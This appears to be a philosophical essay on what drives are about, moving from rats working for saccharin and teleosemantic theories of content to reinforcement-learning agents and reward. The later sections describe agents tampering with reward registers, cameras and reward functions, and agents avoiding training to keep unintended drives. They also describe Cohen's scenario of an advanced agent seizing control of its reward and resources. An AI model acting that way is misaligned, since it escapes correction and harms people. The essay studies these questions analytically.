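The reward theory of desire needs an account of what a representation is about, and one popular account is that it is about whatever evolution or learning shaped it to track. Some philosophers apply the same idea directly to desires, holding that a desire is for the effect that explains why it exists, even if something else now makes the desire go away. The taste for sweetness is a good test case because sweet foods in nature usually contain sugar, which supplies energy, while saccharin tastes sweet and supplies none.

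### Rats that work for saccharin

*Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin*, by Valenstein and Weber, summarises the experiments that the psychologists Sheffield and Roby published in 1950, in which hungry rats could get saccharin, along with similar work. Rats prefer a saccharin solution to water, and they learn tasks when saccharin is the only reward. Saccharin passes through the body chemically unchanged, and rats that drink it go on eating as much as before. Sheffield and Roby therefore compared their experiments to sham feeding, in which an animal eats but gets no nourishment.

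If a reward were always a reduction in some bodily need, as the drive-reduction theory implies, saccharin should not reward a hungry rat. Yet rats' preference for saccharin persists over repeated tests. If they had only learned to associate sweetness with food, the preference should fade as they keep tasting sweetness without getting calories. Newborn rats also prefer saccharin to a solution of lactose, the sugar in their mother's milk. According to *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation*, rats press a bar for saccharin at similar rates whether or not they have gone without food.

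Rats may even choose saccharin over calories. In *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion*, rats on restricted food could press for saccharin or for a glucose solution. They preferred saccharin from the second five-day block onwards, and still preferred it as the experimenters raised the glucose concentration from 4 to 8 per cent. The experiment was small, with five control rats and ten with brain lesions, but both groups behaved the same way.

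Valenstein and Weber object that a substance with no calories may still affect the body. They gave rats a dose of insulin that killed about half of untreated animals, then let them drink saccharin, water or glucose. Over nine tests, significantly more rats died in the saccharin groups than in the water groups. In one test, all the rats that drank saccharin died, while a third of those on water survived. Glucose protected the rats. Valenstein and Weber speculatively suggest that saccharin makes the pancreas release more insulin. This would lower a hungry rat's blood sugar, so it would hardly help the drive-reduction theory. The experiment leaves open whether saccharin relieves some need other than energy.

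Energy without the taste is a weaker reward. Berridge describes rats that would not press a bar for nutrients delivered straight to the stomach, but did press when they also got a mouthful of saccharin. In other studies, rats did work for nutrients delivered this way, but took in only about 30 per cent of their normal calories. But energy does have some effect on learning. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes a 1968 experiment by Garvin Holman in which hungry rats drank a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and then received liquid food through a tube into the stomach. They came to prefer the flavour that went with the food. So a rat learns from at least two signals, one from the tongue and one that depends on what happens after swallowing.

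### Desires defined by their selected effects

Whyte's theory implies that the rat's drive is for sweetness, because sweetness satisfies it and reinforces the pressing. The claim that the drive is for energy has to rest on something other than the rat's present reactions. Teleosemantic theories, which explain content by biological function, appeal to what the drive was selected for in the past.

The most common view among these philosophers is that a thing's function is whatever past things of its type did that led selection to preserve the type. Hearts make a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but their function is to pump, because we have hearts as a result of our ancestors' hearts pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, so the gland is malfunctioning. An account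 of desire must likewise allow for desires that fail to bring about what they are for.

David Papineau identifies the content of a desire with "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce". Some past process of selection must have favoured the desire because it produced that effect. The process may be natural selection, where the effect made the creature's ancestors fitter, or learning, where the effect rewarded the creature itself. Papineau then applies success semantics to beliefs, much as Whyte does, but he avoids defining beliefs and desires in terms of each other by using a desire's selection history to fix its content.

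Ruth Millikan starts from the parts of a creature that produce a representation and the parts that use it. When a frog sees something small, dark and moving, its visual system produces a signal, and its prey-catching system responds by darting out the tongue. Frogs have this system because it fed their ancestors when the signal coincided with food. The signal therefore means "frog food here", even though the frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value. A desire works in the opposite direction, so its content is whatever the parts that respond to it have the function of bringing about.

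Both theories seem to imply that the drive to seek sweet things is a drive for food energy. Rats that sought out sweet things left more descendants because those things nourished them. A rat that drinks saccharin has made a mistake, even if it is content and keeps coming back. It would be a mistake even if a rat with a perfect palate could not discover it, so neither theory depends on Whyte's normal conditions.

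Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows a drawback of this view. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures, some of whom inherit a mutation that puts their brains into state B when they see something red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise or some red flowers. The climb happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for this reason. On Millikan's theory, B represents a place without snorf, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it. Pietroski thinks they obviously want to see red.

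The saccharin bottle plays the same role for the rat as the red flag does for the kimu. Millikan accepts her theory's verdict on the kimu, and argues that what a representation is about need not be what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent food as nutritious, since nutritional value is invisible. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. In the same way, energy may be a better reason to drink than sweetness. But the food-restricted rats that passed over glucose make this reply less convincing. If they wanted energy, they chose the wrong bottle for weeks with the right one next to it. A desire for sweetness explains their choice better, though it does not explain why rats have that desire.

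### The distality problem

Selection may not single out energy as the drive's content. Sweet taste and energy went together in the rats' past, so a drive that led them to one also led them to the other. This is an example of the distality problem, the difficulty of explaining why a state is about something distant rather than something nearer that goes with it.

Dretske illustrated it with bacteria that are harmed by oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that point towards magnetic north, which in their part of the ocean leads them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up to their deaths. In that case the magnets have misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured the magnets because they indicated low oxygen by indicating the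 direction of the field.

Dretske answered that a creature represents the distant state only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect that state. Without this requirement, even a creature with two ways of detecting low oxygen could be representing "magnetic north or dim light" instead. His critics doubt that learning solves the problem, and the requirement seems too strong for inborn drives, such as the newborn rat's taste for saccharin.

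Papineau's problem is to exclude a desire's later effects. A desire for food leads to eating, then to the uptake of nutrients, and eventually to survival and offspring. He proposes that the desire's content is its "specific function", roughly its most immediate effect at the level where we treat the desire as a single component. This excludes the uptake of nutrients and offspring. But it does not obviously help someone who thinks the drive for sweet things is for energy. The rat tastes the drink before it gets any energy from it, so the sweet taste is the more immediate effect.

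Karen Neander's answer is more promising, though it concerns perception and not desire. A frog can respond to a fly only by responding to the light the fly reflects. Selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object that reflected it, and not the other way round. The frog's visual signal therefore represents the object and not the light. Neander doesn't think the signal represents the object as food, because the frog's visual system cannot respond to nutritional value and so cannot have been selected for doing so. On her view, the signal means only that something small, dark and moving is there.

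We can adapt her asymmetry to desires by removing one of the two effects and asking whether selection would still have favoured the drive. If sweet things had never supplied energy, rats that sought them would have gained nothing. If the same things had supplied energy but tasted of nothing, rats that still sought them would have gained just as much. So the drive spread because of the energy, not the sweetness. This removal test supports the outcome reading of the rat's drive, whether or not the rat can tell saccharin from sugar.

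### What training selects

The register agent's behaviour came from learning, not evolution, and the removal test gives the opposite result. Suppose the robot's estimate of the value of opening a box starts at 0, each trial ends when the box is open, and each update moves the estimate halfway to the reward just received.

| Trial | Food and a 1 | A 1 and no food | Food and no 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
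| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |

The first two columns are the same because the food affects the calculation only through the register. Without the 1, the robot would have learned nothing from the food and could even have lost what it had already learned. If the sensor failed after the third normal trial, the next box of food would cut the estimate from 0.875 to about 0.44. If a trial did not end when the box opened, the sight of food could still raise the estimate for a while, but only because a 1 had followed it before.

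This seems to favour the signal reading, and Butlin's account of functions in machine learning points the same way. Training preserves some of a system's features and changes others. Butlin holds that the function of a preserved feature is to bring about the effect that caused its preservation. An effect causes preservation by contributing to the right kind of feedback. The goals he attributes to whole systems concern reward, though he does not offer this as an account of what a person has in mind when pursuing a goal.

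However, the removal test also leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone accepts. Energy helped the rats' ancestors to spread their genes only because it helped them to have offspring. Natural selection would have favoured a drive that brought additional offspring without energy, but not one that brought energy without additional offspring. By the same reasoning, the taste for sweetness is a drive for offspring, and so are hunger, thirst and fear. Natural selection preserves a drive through offspring, but we don't usually take offspring to be what the drive is for. A defender of the outcome reading can say the same of the 1 in the register, through which training preserves a behaviour.

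If so, we should look for the content earlier in the chain of effects, as Papineau does. That rule favours sweet taste over energy for the rat, and it supports the outcome reading for the robot, because the food arrives before the 1. It doesn't settle whether the robot's drive is about food, because the weight on the tray's sensor also comes before the 1, and a pebble has weight too. But the fact that only the signal enters the updates no longer supports the signal reading.

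The 1 also quiets the robot, whereas a rat's drive does not stop when the rat has young. But this difference doesn't matter on a theory that defines content by history, so appealing to it amounts to a return to Russell or Whyte.

A more serious difficulty arises after the robot discovers the switch. Some philosophers define functions by *recent* selection, because penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight, although their ancestors' forelimbs did. If the robot is still learning, each press of the switch makes the next more likely, and this is due only to the 1 in the register, since no food arrives. The first press may be a mistake about food, but after thousands of presses the drive's recent history supports the view that it is for putting a 1 in the register. The rat's inherited drive is less likely to change in this way, because rats that lived on saccharin would starve,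 so natural selection could not preserve the drive for leading to saccharin. Nothing in the robot's training penalises a trial without food.

### Selection by the designers

Engineers also select among learning systems. An engineer who finds that a robot's register fills with 1s while the food stays in the boxes will replace the sensor, rewrite the reward or scrap the robot. Butlin notes that learning is always a product of natural selection or design, so forms of learning have functions of their own. The robot's training may therefore have the function of getting food delivered, even though each update depends only on the register.

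| Process | The signal without the outcome | The outcome without the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection of the taste for sweetness | Sweetness without energy: the drive does not spread | Energy without sweetness: the drive spreads |
| Training of the robot | A 1 without food: the behaviour grows stronger | Food without a 1: the behaviour does not |
| Engineers choosing among robots | 1s without food: they scrap the robot | Food without 1s: they keep the robot |

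The engineers' choices resemble natural selection more than training, but they support the outcome reading only if the robots differed in what they learned. Suppose the engineers train 20 robots, of which 14 learn to open boxes and 6 learn to drop pebbles on the sensor. If the engineers count the food and scrap those 6, the other 14 survive because they deliver food. If all 20 had opened boxes, choosing by food and choosing by 1s would have given the same result, and we could infer nothing from the choice about what the drive is for.

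Even in the first case, it is not clear that the engineers selected the drives of the 14 survivors. Each drive came from its robot's own training, in which only the 1s counted. If the engineers copy the survivors into a thousand new robots, the drives of the copies do exist because the originals delivered food. An original and its copy would then have different desires despite being internally identical. Teleosemanticists generally accept such consequences. Their theories imply, for example, that Swampman has no desires, since he has no history. Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman are wrong, much as people once found it natural to think that there could be water that was not H₂O.

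Another objection is that the engineers select robots for getting food because they want food. A theory meant to explain how any creature comes to want anything cannot take the engineers' desire for granted. The objection matters less if we only want to know what the robot's drive is for. A sheepdog herds because breeders, for their own reasons, kept dogs that herded, but the drive belongs to the dog. Nicholas Shea, whose theory of representation also relies on history, allows functions that come from design as well as from selection or learning.

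Engineers also rely on signals. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, which rates how likely people are to repay a loan. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases, and each update depended on how far its rating was from a human assessor's. Whether the borrowers had repaid their loans played no part. If the bank also judges the finished system by its agreement with the assessors, then neither the training nor the bank's choice favours reading a high rating as "creditworthy" over reading it as "what an assessor would call creditworthy". If the bank instead checks the ratings against later defaults, the first reading has more support. So the strength of the reply that designers also select depends on how well the designers can check the outcome.

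Where they do have access, the function belongs most clearly to the register. Engineers install, test and repair it so that it tracks food, which makes a 1 without food a false signal. On the reward theory, the robot then desires food. But on Butlin's account, the robot can still have the goal of getting more 1s, because a part's function can differ from the goal of the whole system.

### A theory that looks forward

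Some philosophers doubt that history can determine what a state represents. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, poses a dilemma for Dretske. If a state represents only what it always accompanied during learning, animals couldn't make errors while learning, but they plainly do. If a looser correlation is enough, the state correlates with too many things. For the register agent, even the strict requirement doesn't separate food from the 1.

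Buckner's theory instead holds that a representation is about whatever learning from errors would make it track better, if it changed at all. His three-year-old daughter called a tiger at the zoo a "big kitty". Buckner argues that she already had a representation of cats, because she would predictably learn from such mistakes to tell cats from tigers. The frog will never learn to stop snapping at pellets. On this theory, a creature that can never learn to correct a response lacks the content that would make that response a mistake.

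The preference for saccharin looks like the frog's snapping, since rats do not lose it with experience. But Swithers and Davidson suggest that animals use sweet taste to predict how many calories a food contains, and that sweet foods without calories may weaken this link and so disturb the control of energy intake. If they are right, the rat does correct its body's expectation that sweet food will bring calories. That expectation may then be about calories, while the rat's preference is still for sweetness.

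The robot's estimates of value also respond to errors, but only errors about the register. They fall when a full box has a dead sensor and rise when the switch produces a 1, so they come to track the register more closely. Buckner's theory, though, is about richer learners, which predict their own sensory input and revise their representations when the predictions fail. If we give the robot a network that predicts what its camera will see, then after a few presses the network will predict an empty tray and represent food separately from the 1. The robot can then have beliefs about food even if its drive is for the register, which success semantics seemed to rule out.

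This doesn't show that the drive is for food. A robot that correctly predicts the tray will be empty has no error left to correct, but it still presses the switch. Buckner's theory would support the outcome reading only if the representation of food, as it improved, also came to control when the drive stops. His definition applies only to learning that functions *properly*. A critic can ask whether anything makes learning proper other than the history Buckner hoped to do without.

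### Drives with several parts

*Desire homuncularism*, an abstract on caring in artificial systems, takes up Daniel Dennett's late suggestion that a genuine mind needs parts that themselves care in simpler ways. It connects this with teleosemantics, arguing that content requires a purpose richer than a thermostat's. A company still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but a volunteer club's aims shift as members join or leave, because they come from what the members want. Someone could fake the company's profit by altering a spreadsheet, but to fake the club's success they would have to deceive each member about a different thing. According to the abstract, goals made of many smaller ones are therefore more firmly about the world and harder to wirehead, whereas the goals of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, are "thin".

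The rat is more like the club than the robot is, because the robot has only one register that can give a false reading. Saccharin affects the rat's tongue as sugar does, but it doesn't produce the later effect of nutrients that changed the preferences of Holman's rats.

A drive whose signals are hard to fake may still not be about the outcome. Metoyer's agents had three needs, and a single action reset them all. Dretske's point about the bacteria also applies to a creature with ten signals, because its drive could be for the ten signals and not for the food that normally produces them. More signals do rule out many easy substitutes. Very little except food would quiet the drive of a rat that learned from its tongue, stomach and blood sugar, so the outcome reading and the signal reading would disagree about far fewer of the things it could actually find.

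## A planning agent that declines to press its reward button

Saccharin or a switch on the wall can take over a creature's drive only if the creature tries it. Rats taste what they find, and the register agent found its switch by moving around and trying things. An agent that plans can consider an action without performing it, so it may work out what the switch does and still not press it. If it leaves the switch alone, there seems to be a good case that its drive was never for the reward signal.

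### How a planning agent chooses

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Steve Byrnes, 2021) describes this kind of planning agent. The agent builds a model of the world that predicts the results of its actions. It also learns a value function, which estimates how much reward a situation will bring over time. It imagines the results of several plans, scores each result with the value function, and carries out the plan with the highest score.

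The reward signal plays no part in this scoring. The agent can only estimate how much reward an imagined event would produce, and the real signal arrives only when the event happens. If the signal differs from the estimate, a learning process moves the estimate towards the signal, which affects later choices but not the one just made.

Byrnes pictures this as an agent with desires and "a little demon", representing the learning process, that edits them. If the agent gives some event 10 points and the signal turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the score of whatever the agent had in mind at the time, using a simple rule that doesn't depend on what the desires are about. Agent and demon together tend to maximise reward, but the agent does the planning, and it pursues whatever it desires. Byrnes therefore holds that a planning agent is generally not trying to maximise the reward signal.

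### Four presses of the button

Suppose the register agent now plans in this way. On each trial it can fetch food from a box or press a button that writes a 1 to the register. Either action turns the drive off and ends the trial. Fetching food takes one step longer, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so training has brought its estimate for fetching food to 0.9. It has never pressed the button, and its estimate for doing so is 0. It therefore fetches food on every trial, although pressing the button would bring more discounted reward.

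The engineers then make the robot press the button several times. With a learning rate of 0.5, each press moves the button's value V halfway to the signal of 1:

V ← V + 0.5 × (1 − V)

| Forced presses so far | Value of the button | Value of fetching food | What the robot does if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | Fetches food |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Fetches food |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Fetches food |
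| 3 | 0.875 | 0.9 | Fetches food |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.9 | Presses the button |

If the engineers stop after three presses, the robot goes back to fetching food and never touches the button again. If they stop after four, it keeps pressing the button on its own, and each press brings the estimate closer to 1.

The example depends on the button's value starting at 0. The robot's model may correctly predict that a press will put a 1 in the register. If the robot had learned to value a 1 in the register, it would therefore give the button a high score and press it at the first opportunity. So the example assumes that the robot learned to value food and not the register.

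Byrnes suggests two reasons why this might happen. One is that credit may go mainly to events just before the reward, and the signal itself comes slightly too late. He calls the other "Finders Keepers". The estimates change only when a prediction is wrong, so whatever first predicts the reward well tends to keep the credit. For example, a child learns that eating candy predicts certain reward signals. If she later learns that certain events in her brain predict them too, this alone doesn't make her want those events, because candy already predicts the signals and there is no error to correct.

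The same can happen in the robot. Suppose the value of a scene is the sum of a weight for food and a weight for a 1 in the register. If the robot can detect only food early in training, the food weight rises to 1 and accounts for the whole reward, so the register's weight stays at 0 when the engineers later let the robot read the register. If the robot could detect both from the start and the weights changed at the same rate, each would reach 0.5. The untried button would then score 0.5, so the robot would still prefer food but would press the button if there were no food. It would have what Byrnes calls a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward, other things being equal. He thinks almost all humans have something like this, but hardly anyone cares about reward alone.

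### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument that trained agents do not pursue reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. He thinks training will not usually produce such agents, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it rather than giving the agent a goal.

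In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The AI is presumably processing information about trash at the time, so the presses strengthen habits such as grabbing trash that comes into view. Later the AI learns that the button strengthens its habits. Turner argues that its present habits still give it no reason to seize the button, because nothing in training has strengthened a tendency to act in order to have its habits strengthened. Turner thinks an agent could come to care about reward if it already acted because it expected reward and the reward then strengthened that way of thinking, but doesn't expect this by default.

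In response to the objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal. If the goal is the only red object around, it also selects for reaching red objects. This is a good argument against inferring the signal reading from the training process, but it counts equally against inferring the outcome reading, since the agent might have learned to pursue red objects.

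Turner later added that the essay is about algorithms that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without the built-in planning that Byrnes describes, though he thought its main lessons would also apply to algorithms with such planning.

### What the drive was for before the first press

Before the robot had ever pressed the button, a press would have met Whyte's two conditions, because it would have quenched the drive and reinforced the pressing. On his account, then, getting a 1 from the button was always part of the drive's content, and the robot passed up something it wanted each time it walked past the button to the box. But if content depends on what now guides the robot's choices, the drive was for food, because scenes with food in them got the high scores. Pober's version of the reward theory is close to this second view, since it ties desires to expected reward.

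Whyte's conditions make the robot's behaviour puzzling. It has one drive, its model correctly predicts that the button will write a 1 to the register, and it still takes the longer route. A person might do this because of some other desire, but the robot has none. A defender of Whyte could say that the robot doesn't know the button would satisfy its drive, and that its estimate of 0 amounts to a false belief about this.

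Tying content to the scores explains why the robot goes to the box. It also gives the drive a content after engineers stop the learning, which Whyte's conditions do not. But it makes error hard to explain. Suppose a fault in the learning process gives a high score to standing by a blank wall, and the robot goes there. If the scores fix the content, the robot now wants to stand by the wall, and we cannot say that the score is mistaken. Like the reward theory, this view also needs an account of representation, since the part of the model that carries the high score might represent weight on the tray rather than food.

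### Did the presses reveal a desire or replace one?

After four presses, the robot prefers the button. Either it learned from the presses what its drive had been for all along, or the presses gave it a new drive for something else.

The argument that the presses revealed the desire is that the robot learns in the same way when it discovers a new source of food. Suppose there is a second box that the robot has never opened, with an estimated value of 0. If the engineers make the robot open it, and the food arrives as quickly as the button's 1, its value also goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375. We would say that the robot had found another way to get what it wanted, not that it had acquired a new desire. The presses also leave the register, the learning rule and the circuit that turns off the drive unchanged.

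The new preference is also easy to undo. If the engineers cut the wire between the button and the register, a single press lowers the button's value from 0.9375 to about 0.47, and the robot returns to the food. It is natural to say that the robot learned what the button does, and then learned that the button had stopped working. It would be odd to say that the robot lost its desire for food over four presses and regained it after one.

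A planning robot can come to prefer the second box without opening it. If its camera shows food inside, its model predicts food, which already scores highly. Information about the button doesn't change its choice in this way, because the robot already predicts that the button will write a 1 and gives this no value. Byrnes makes the same point in *Reward button alignment* (2025), where he considers training an AI to want a human to press a reward button. He argues that telling the AI about the button is not enough and that it needs a few "hits" first, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing about them.

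This suggests testing whether accurate information about an action would make the agent prefer it. If so, the action serves a desire the agent already has. If only the experience would make the agent prefer it, the experience has changed the desire. By this test, the presses replaced the robot's desire. But the test is too strict for some human desires. Describing the taste of frog legs to Pober's Marge might never have made her want them, yet she plausibly always liked tastes of that kind. A defender of Whyte can say the same about the robot.

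de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, offers another description, on which a reward signal is evidence about what is valuable and the presses have given the robot misleading evidence.

### A person who refuses a drug

People also decline things that would reinforce seeking them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", meaning that one avoids certain situations so as not to acquire the desires they would produce. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he adds that some people go further and alter their own reward signals. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids.

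Suppose a woman has never taken heroin but knows that she would enjoy it. It would also end her present restlessness and make her seek heroin the next time she was restless. On Whyte's conditions, her restlessness is already a desire for heroin, among other things. We could say that her desires for her health and her family outweigh this one. That is a reasonable description of someone who is tempted, but it is strange to say it of someone who feels no pull towards heroin at all. Her knowledge that she would come to want it doesn't show that she wants it now.

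Her refusal supports the view that the drug would replace her desires, since she refuses partly because she foresees that she would care less about her family. The robot's refusal is weaker evidence. As far as the example goes, the robot turns the button down only because the button has a low score, not to protect its interest in food. If the engineers let the robot choose between the button and doing nothing, it would have no reason to avoid the button.

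People also care about reward. Turner imagines offering someone about to eat pizza a choice between the pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without the pizza. He thinks most people would take the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. If he is right, people who refuse heroin may still eat pizza largely for the experience, so their refusal doesn't show that all their desires are for outcomes in the world.

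### Wireheading without wanting reward

Leo Gao replied to Turner in *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* (2022). He agrees that training does not, by default, produce agents that aim at reward, and makes the stronger claim that if the computer that runs an agent is part of the world the agent acts in, the agent's policy cannot care about reward at all.

Gao considers the different policies that would get a high reward. One does what the designers intended. Others change the program that calculates the reward, overwrite the register that stores the result, or cause a particular transistor to misfire. Each aims at some fact about the world, such as the state of a register, and there is no further thing called "reward" for a policy to aim at. A policy might aim to be the one that the learning algorithm selects next, but this is also a fact about the world, and an agent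 could bring it about without any reward.

Gao thinks trained agents can still wirehead, because the policies that get the most reward tamper with the sensors, the reward function or the register, and a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm will tend to find them. Whether an agent wireheads depends on how powerful the algorithm is, how easy tampering is, and which policies the algorithm tends to favour. Pressing the button brings the robot a reward of 1 and fetching food is worth 0.9, so pressing the button is the best policy by the algorithm's own measure. The robot missed it only because it always took the option with the higher estimate. One commenter on Gao's post doubted that a stronger algorithm would overcome this, especially with a clever policy, because what the algorithm can learn depends on what the policy does.

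Gao's argument doesn't rule out the signal reading, because the state of the register is a fact about the world. It does rule out a drive for reward as such, whatever physical thing carries it. Suppose the engineers disconnect the register and use a second one to train the robot and turn off its drive. A robot whose drive was for a 1 in the old register would keep putting a 1 there. Another robot might learn of the change and start putting a 1 in the new register. Gao could say that this second robot wants a 1 in whichever register its training uses, which is still a fact about the world. But we could just as well call this wanting reward, so his strongest claim depends partly on how we use the word "reward".

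Wireheading is something an agent does, while the signal reading is a claim about what its drive is for. If a drive's content depends on what guides choice, the following cases show that an agent can wirehead without the signal reading being true of it, and vice versa.

| Case | Does the robot wirehead? | What is its drive for? |
|---|---|---|
| It declines the button and fetches food | No | Food |
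| The engineers make it press the button once | Yes | Food |
| It learns to value the sight of the button going down | Yes | The button going down |
| It values a 1 in the register, but there is no button | No | A 1 in the register |

Byrnes thinks a robot that can watch someone press its reward button will, after a few presses, come to want the pressing itself, because it is a conspicuous event that reliably comes just before the reward. This drive is for neither the outcome nor the reward signal. If someone cut the wire, the robot would at first press the button anyway, until the missing reward lowered the value it placed on pressing.

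### Agents that explore

Turner's and Byrnes's replies support the outcome reading for a planner that has learned to value food but has not yet had enough experience of the button. How long the planner stays in that state depends partly on how much it explores. Suppose the robot chooses at random between the box and the button on one trial in ten. It will then press the button about once every 20 trials, so it will take about 80 trials, on average, to press it four times. After that it will choose the button on most trials, without an engineer ever forcing it to.

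Turner points out that real agents do not explore everything. Some learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward, but only under conditions such as trying every action again and again. If such a guarantee applied to people, someone would travel across the world to take a drug because it would be very rewarding. An AI that tried everything would soon destroy itself. But the robot has only two available actions, and taking one of them is enough to find the button. For such cases, Turner advises keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do.

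Some agents can adapt to pursue reward without further training. A reply in the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes two neural networks trained to choose between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network with no input learns to choose the left lever. If the levers are swapped after training stops, it keeps choosing the left one. A recurrent network, which has a memory, is trained the same way but also receives a record of its past rewards. After the swap, it chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, although its weights no longer change.

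The record of rewards guides the recurrent network's choice. So even a theory that ties content to what now guides choice seems to support the signal reading here, and Turner's claim about how reward works in training doesn't help the outcome reading. But the levers produce only reward, so the network had no other outcome it could have learned to pursue.

### Agents that foresee the change

A planner that understands its own learning process can predict that four presses will change what it does. Whether this makes it avoid the button depends on whether it scores the future by its present estimates or by the ones it would have later. Suppose it compares ten trials of fetching food with ten trials of pressing the button. By its present estimates, the food is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9 and the presses are worth 0, so it has good reason to avoid the button. By the estimates it would have after many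 presses, each press is worth nearly 1 and all ten nearly 10, so it would press the button as soon as it understood what would happen.

Byrnes expects capable planners to judge plans by their present desires. His example is a man leading a long disarmament project who refuses a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is, because the project would then fail. Turner similarly thinks an AI that cares about putting trash away would not press the button, since pressing it would make the AI stop putting trash away. Unlike the robot that merely gives the button a low score, such an agent avoids it for the sake of the outcome, which makes the outcome reading much more plausible.

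This protection may fail. Byrnes notes that people often welcome changes in their desires and see themselves as growing wiser. He also holds that learning keeps pushing an agent's desires towards whatever the reward function rewards, mistakes included, so a drive for the outcome has to survive every experience that the agent fails to avoid. If an agent rewrites its own reward function even once, a later correction comes too late.

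The same foresight can also protect a drive that the designers did not intend. If the robot had learned to value pebbles on the sensor and foresaw that further training would make it value food instead, it would have as much reason to avoid the training as the food-seeking robot has to avoid the button.

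## A learner that must infer what its reward stands for

The planning robot left its button alone because training had given the button a score of 0. A more sophisticated learner would form hypotheses about what its rewards depend on and test them, instead of relying on the scores it happened to pick up. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such an advanced agent would have an incentive to take control of its reward. If they are right, a planner that has never tried the button is safe only until it can form and test such hypotheses.

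### The box and the camera

Their example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always a correct measure of how good the world is. The designers want an AI agent to make the world better, so they point a camera at the box. Software reads the number in the camera's image and passes it to the agent as a reward, and the agent chooses actions that make the reward as high as possible. Because the box is assumed to be correct, the example sets aside the usual worry that the designers have measured the wrong thing.

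Michael Cohen discusses the example in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He explains that two hypotheses account equally well for every reward the agent has received. The box hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. The two numbers are the same as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

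More training of the same kind does not help the agent decide between the two hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between them only if it is more probable under one than under the other. If the agent starts out thinking the box hypothesis three times as likely as the camera hypothesis, the odds are still 3 to 1 after a million rewards, because both hypotheses predict every reward with certainty.

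To tell the two hypotheses apart, the agent has to make the number on the box differ from the number the camera sees. It might write a 1 on a piece of paper and hold it in front of the lens while the box displays 0.3. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.3 and the camera hypothesis a reward of 1. The agent receives 1, so the box hypothesis is false. According to *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, the agent would then focus on maximising the number its camera sees.

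No experiment could refute the camera hypothesis without also refuting the box hypothesis, because the box affects the reward only through the camera. However, a hypothesis about something even closer to the agent could replace the camera hypothesis. If the agent sent its own number down the wire from the camera to the computer, it would find that the reward follows the wire. Cohen calls the box hypothesis "distal" and the camera hypothesis "proximal", after the distality problem raised by Dretske's bacteria. Unlike the bacteria, which cannot investigate which of two causes their magnets respond to, an agent that can investigate will keep finding that its reward follows the nearer cause.

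### The six assumptions

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the argument and describes cases in which most of them would fail.

| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do | A narrow system may do one task well without any such hypotheses |
| 2. It plans rationally when uncertain, and understands the value of information | Cohen has designed an agent that does not |
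| 3. It does not start out thinking the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis | An agent that only plays chess |
| 4. Experiments cost it little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5. Some plan open to it would give it lasting control of its reward, and it can find that plan | An agent that can only show text to an operator who is shut in with it, and that cares only about rewards it gets before the operator leaves |
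| 6. It can beat less capable agents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win | Cohen thinks this one is clearly true |

Assumptions 5 and 6 concern how dangerous the agent would be, not what its drive is for. Cohen and his colleagues think it would try to use all the energy it could get to protect its camera, leaving none for people. Assumptions 1 to 4 are supposed to show that the agent would run the lens experiment and act on the result.

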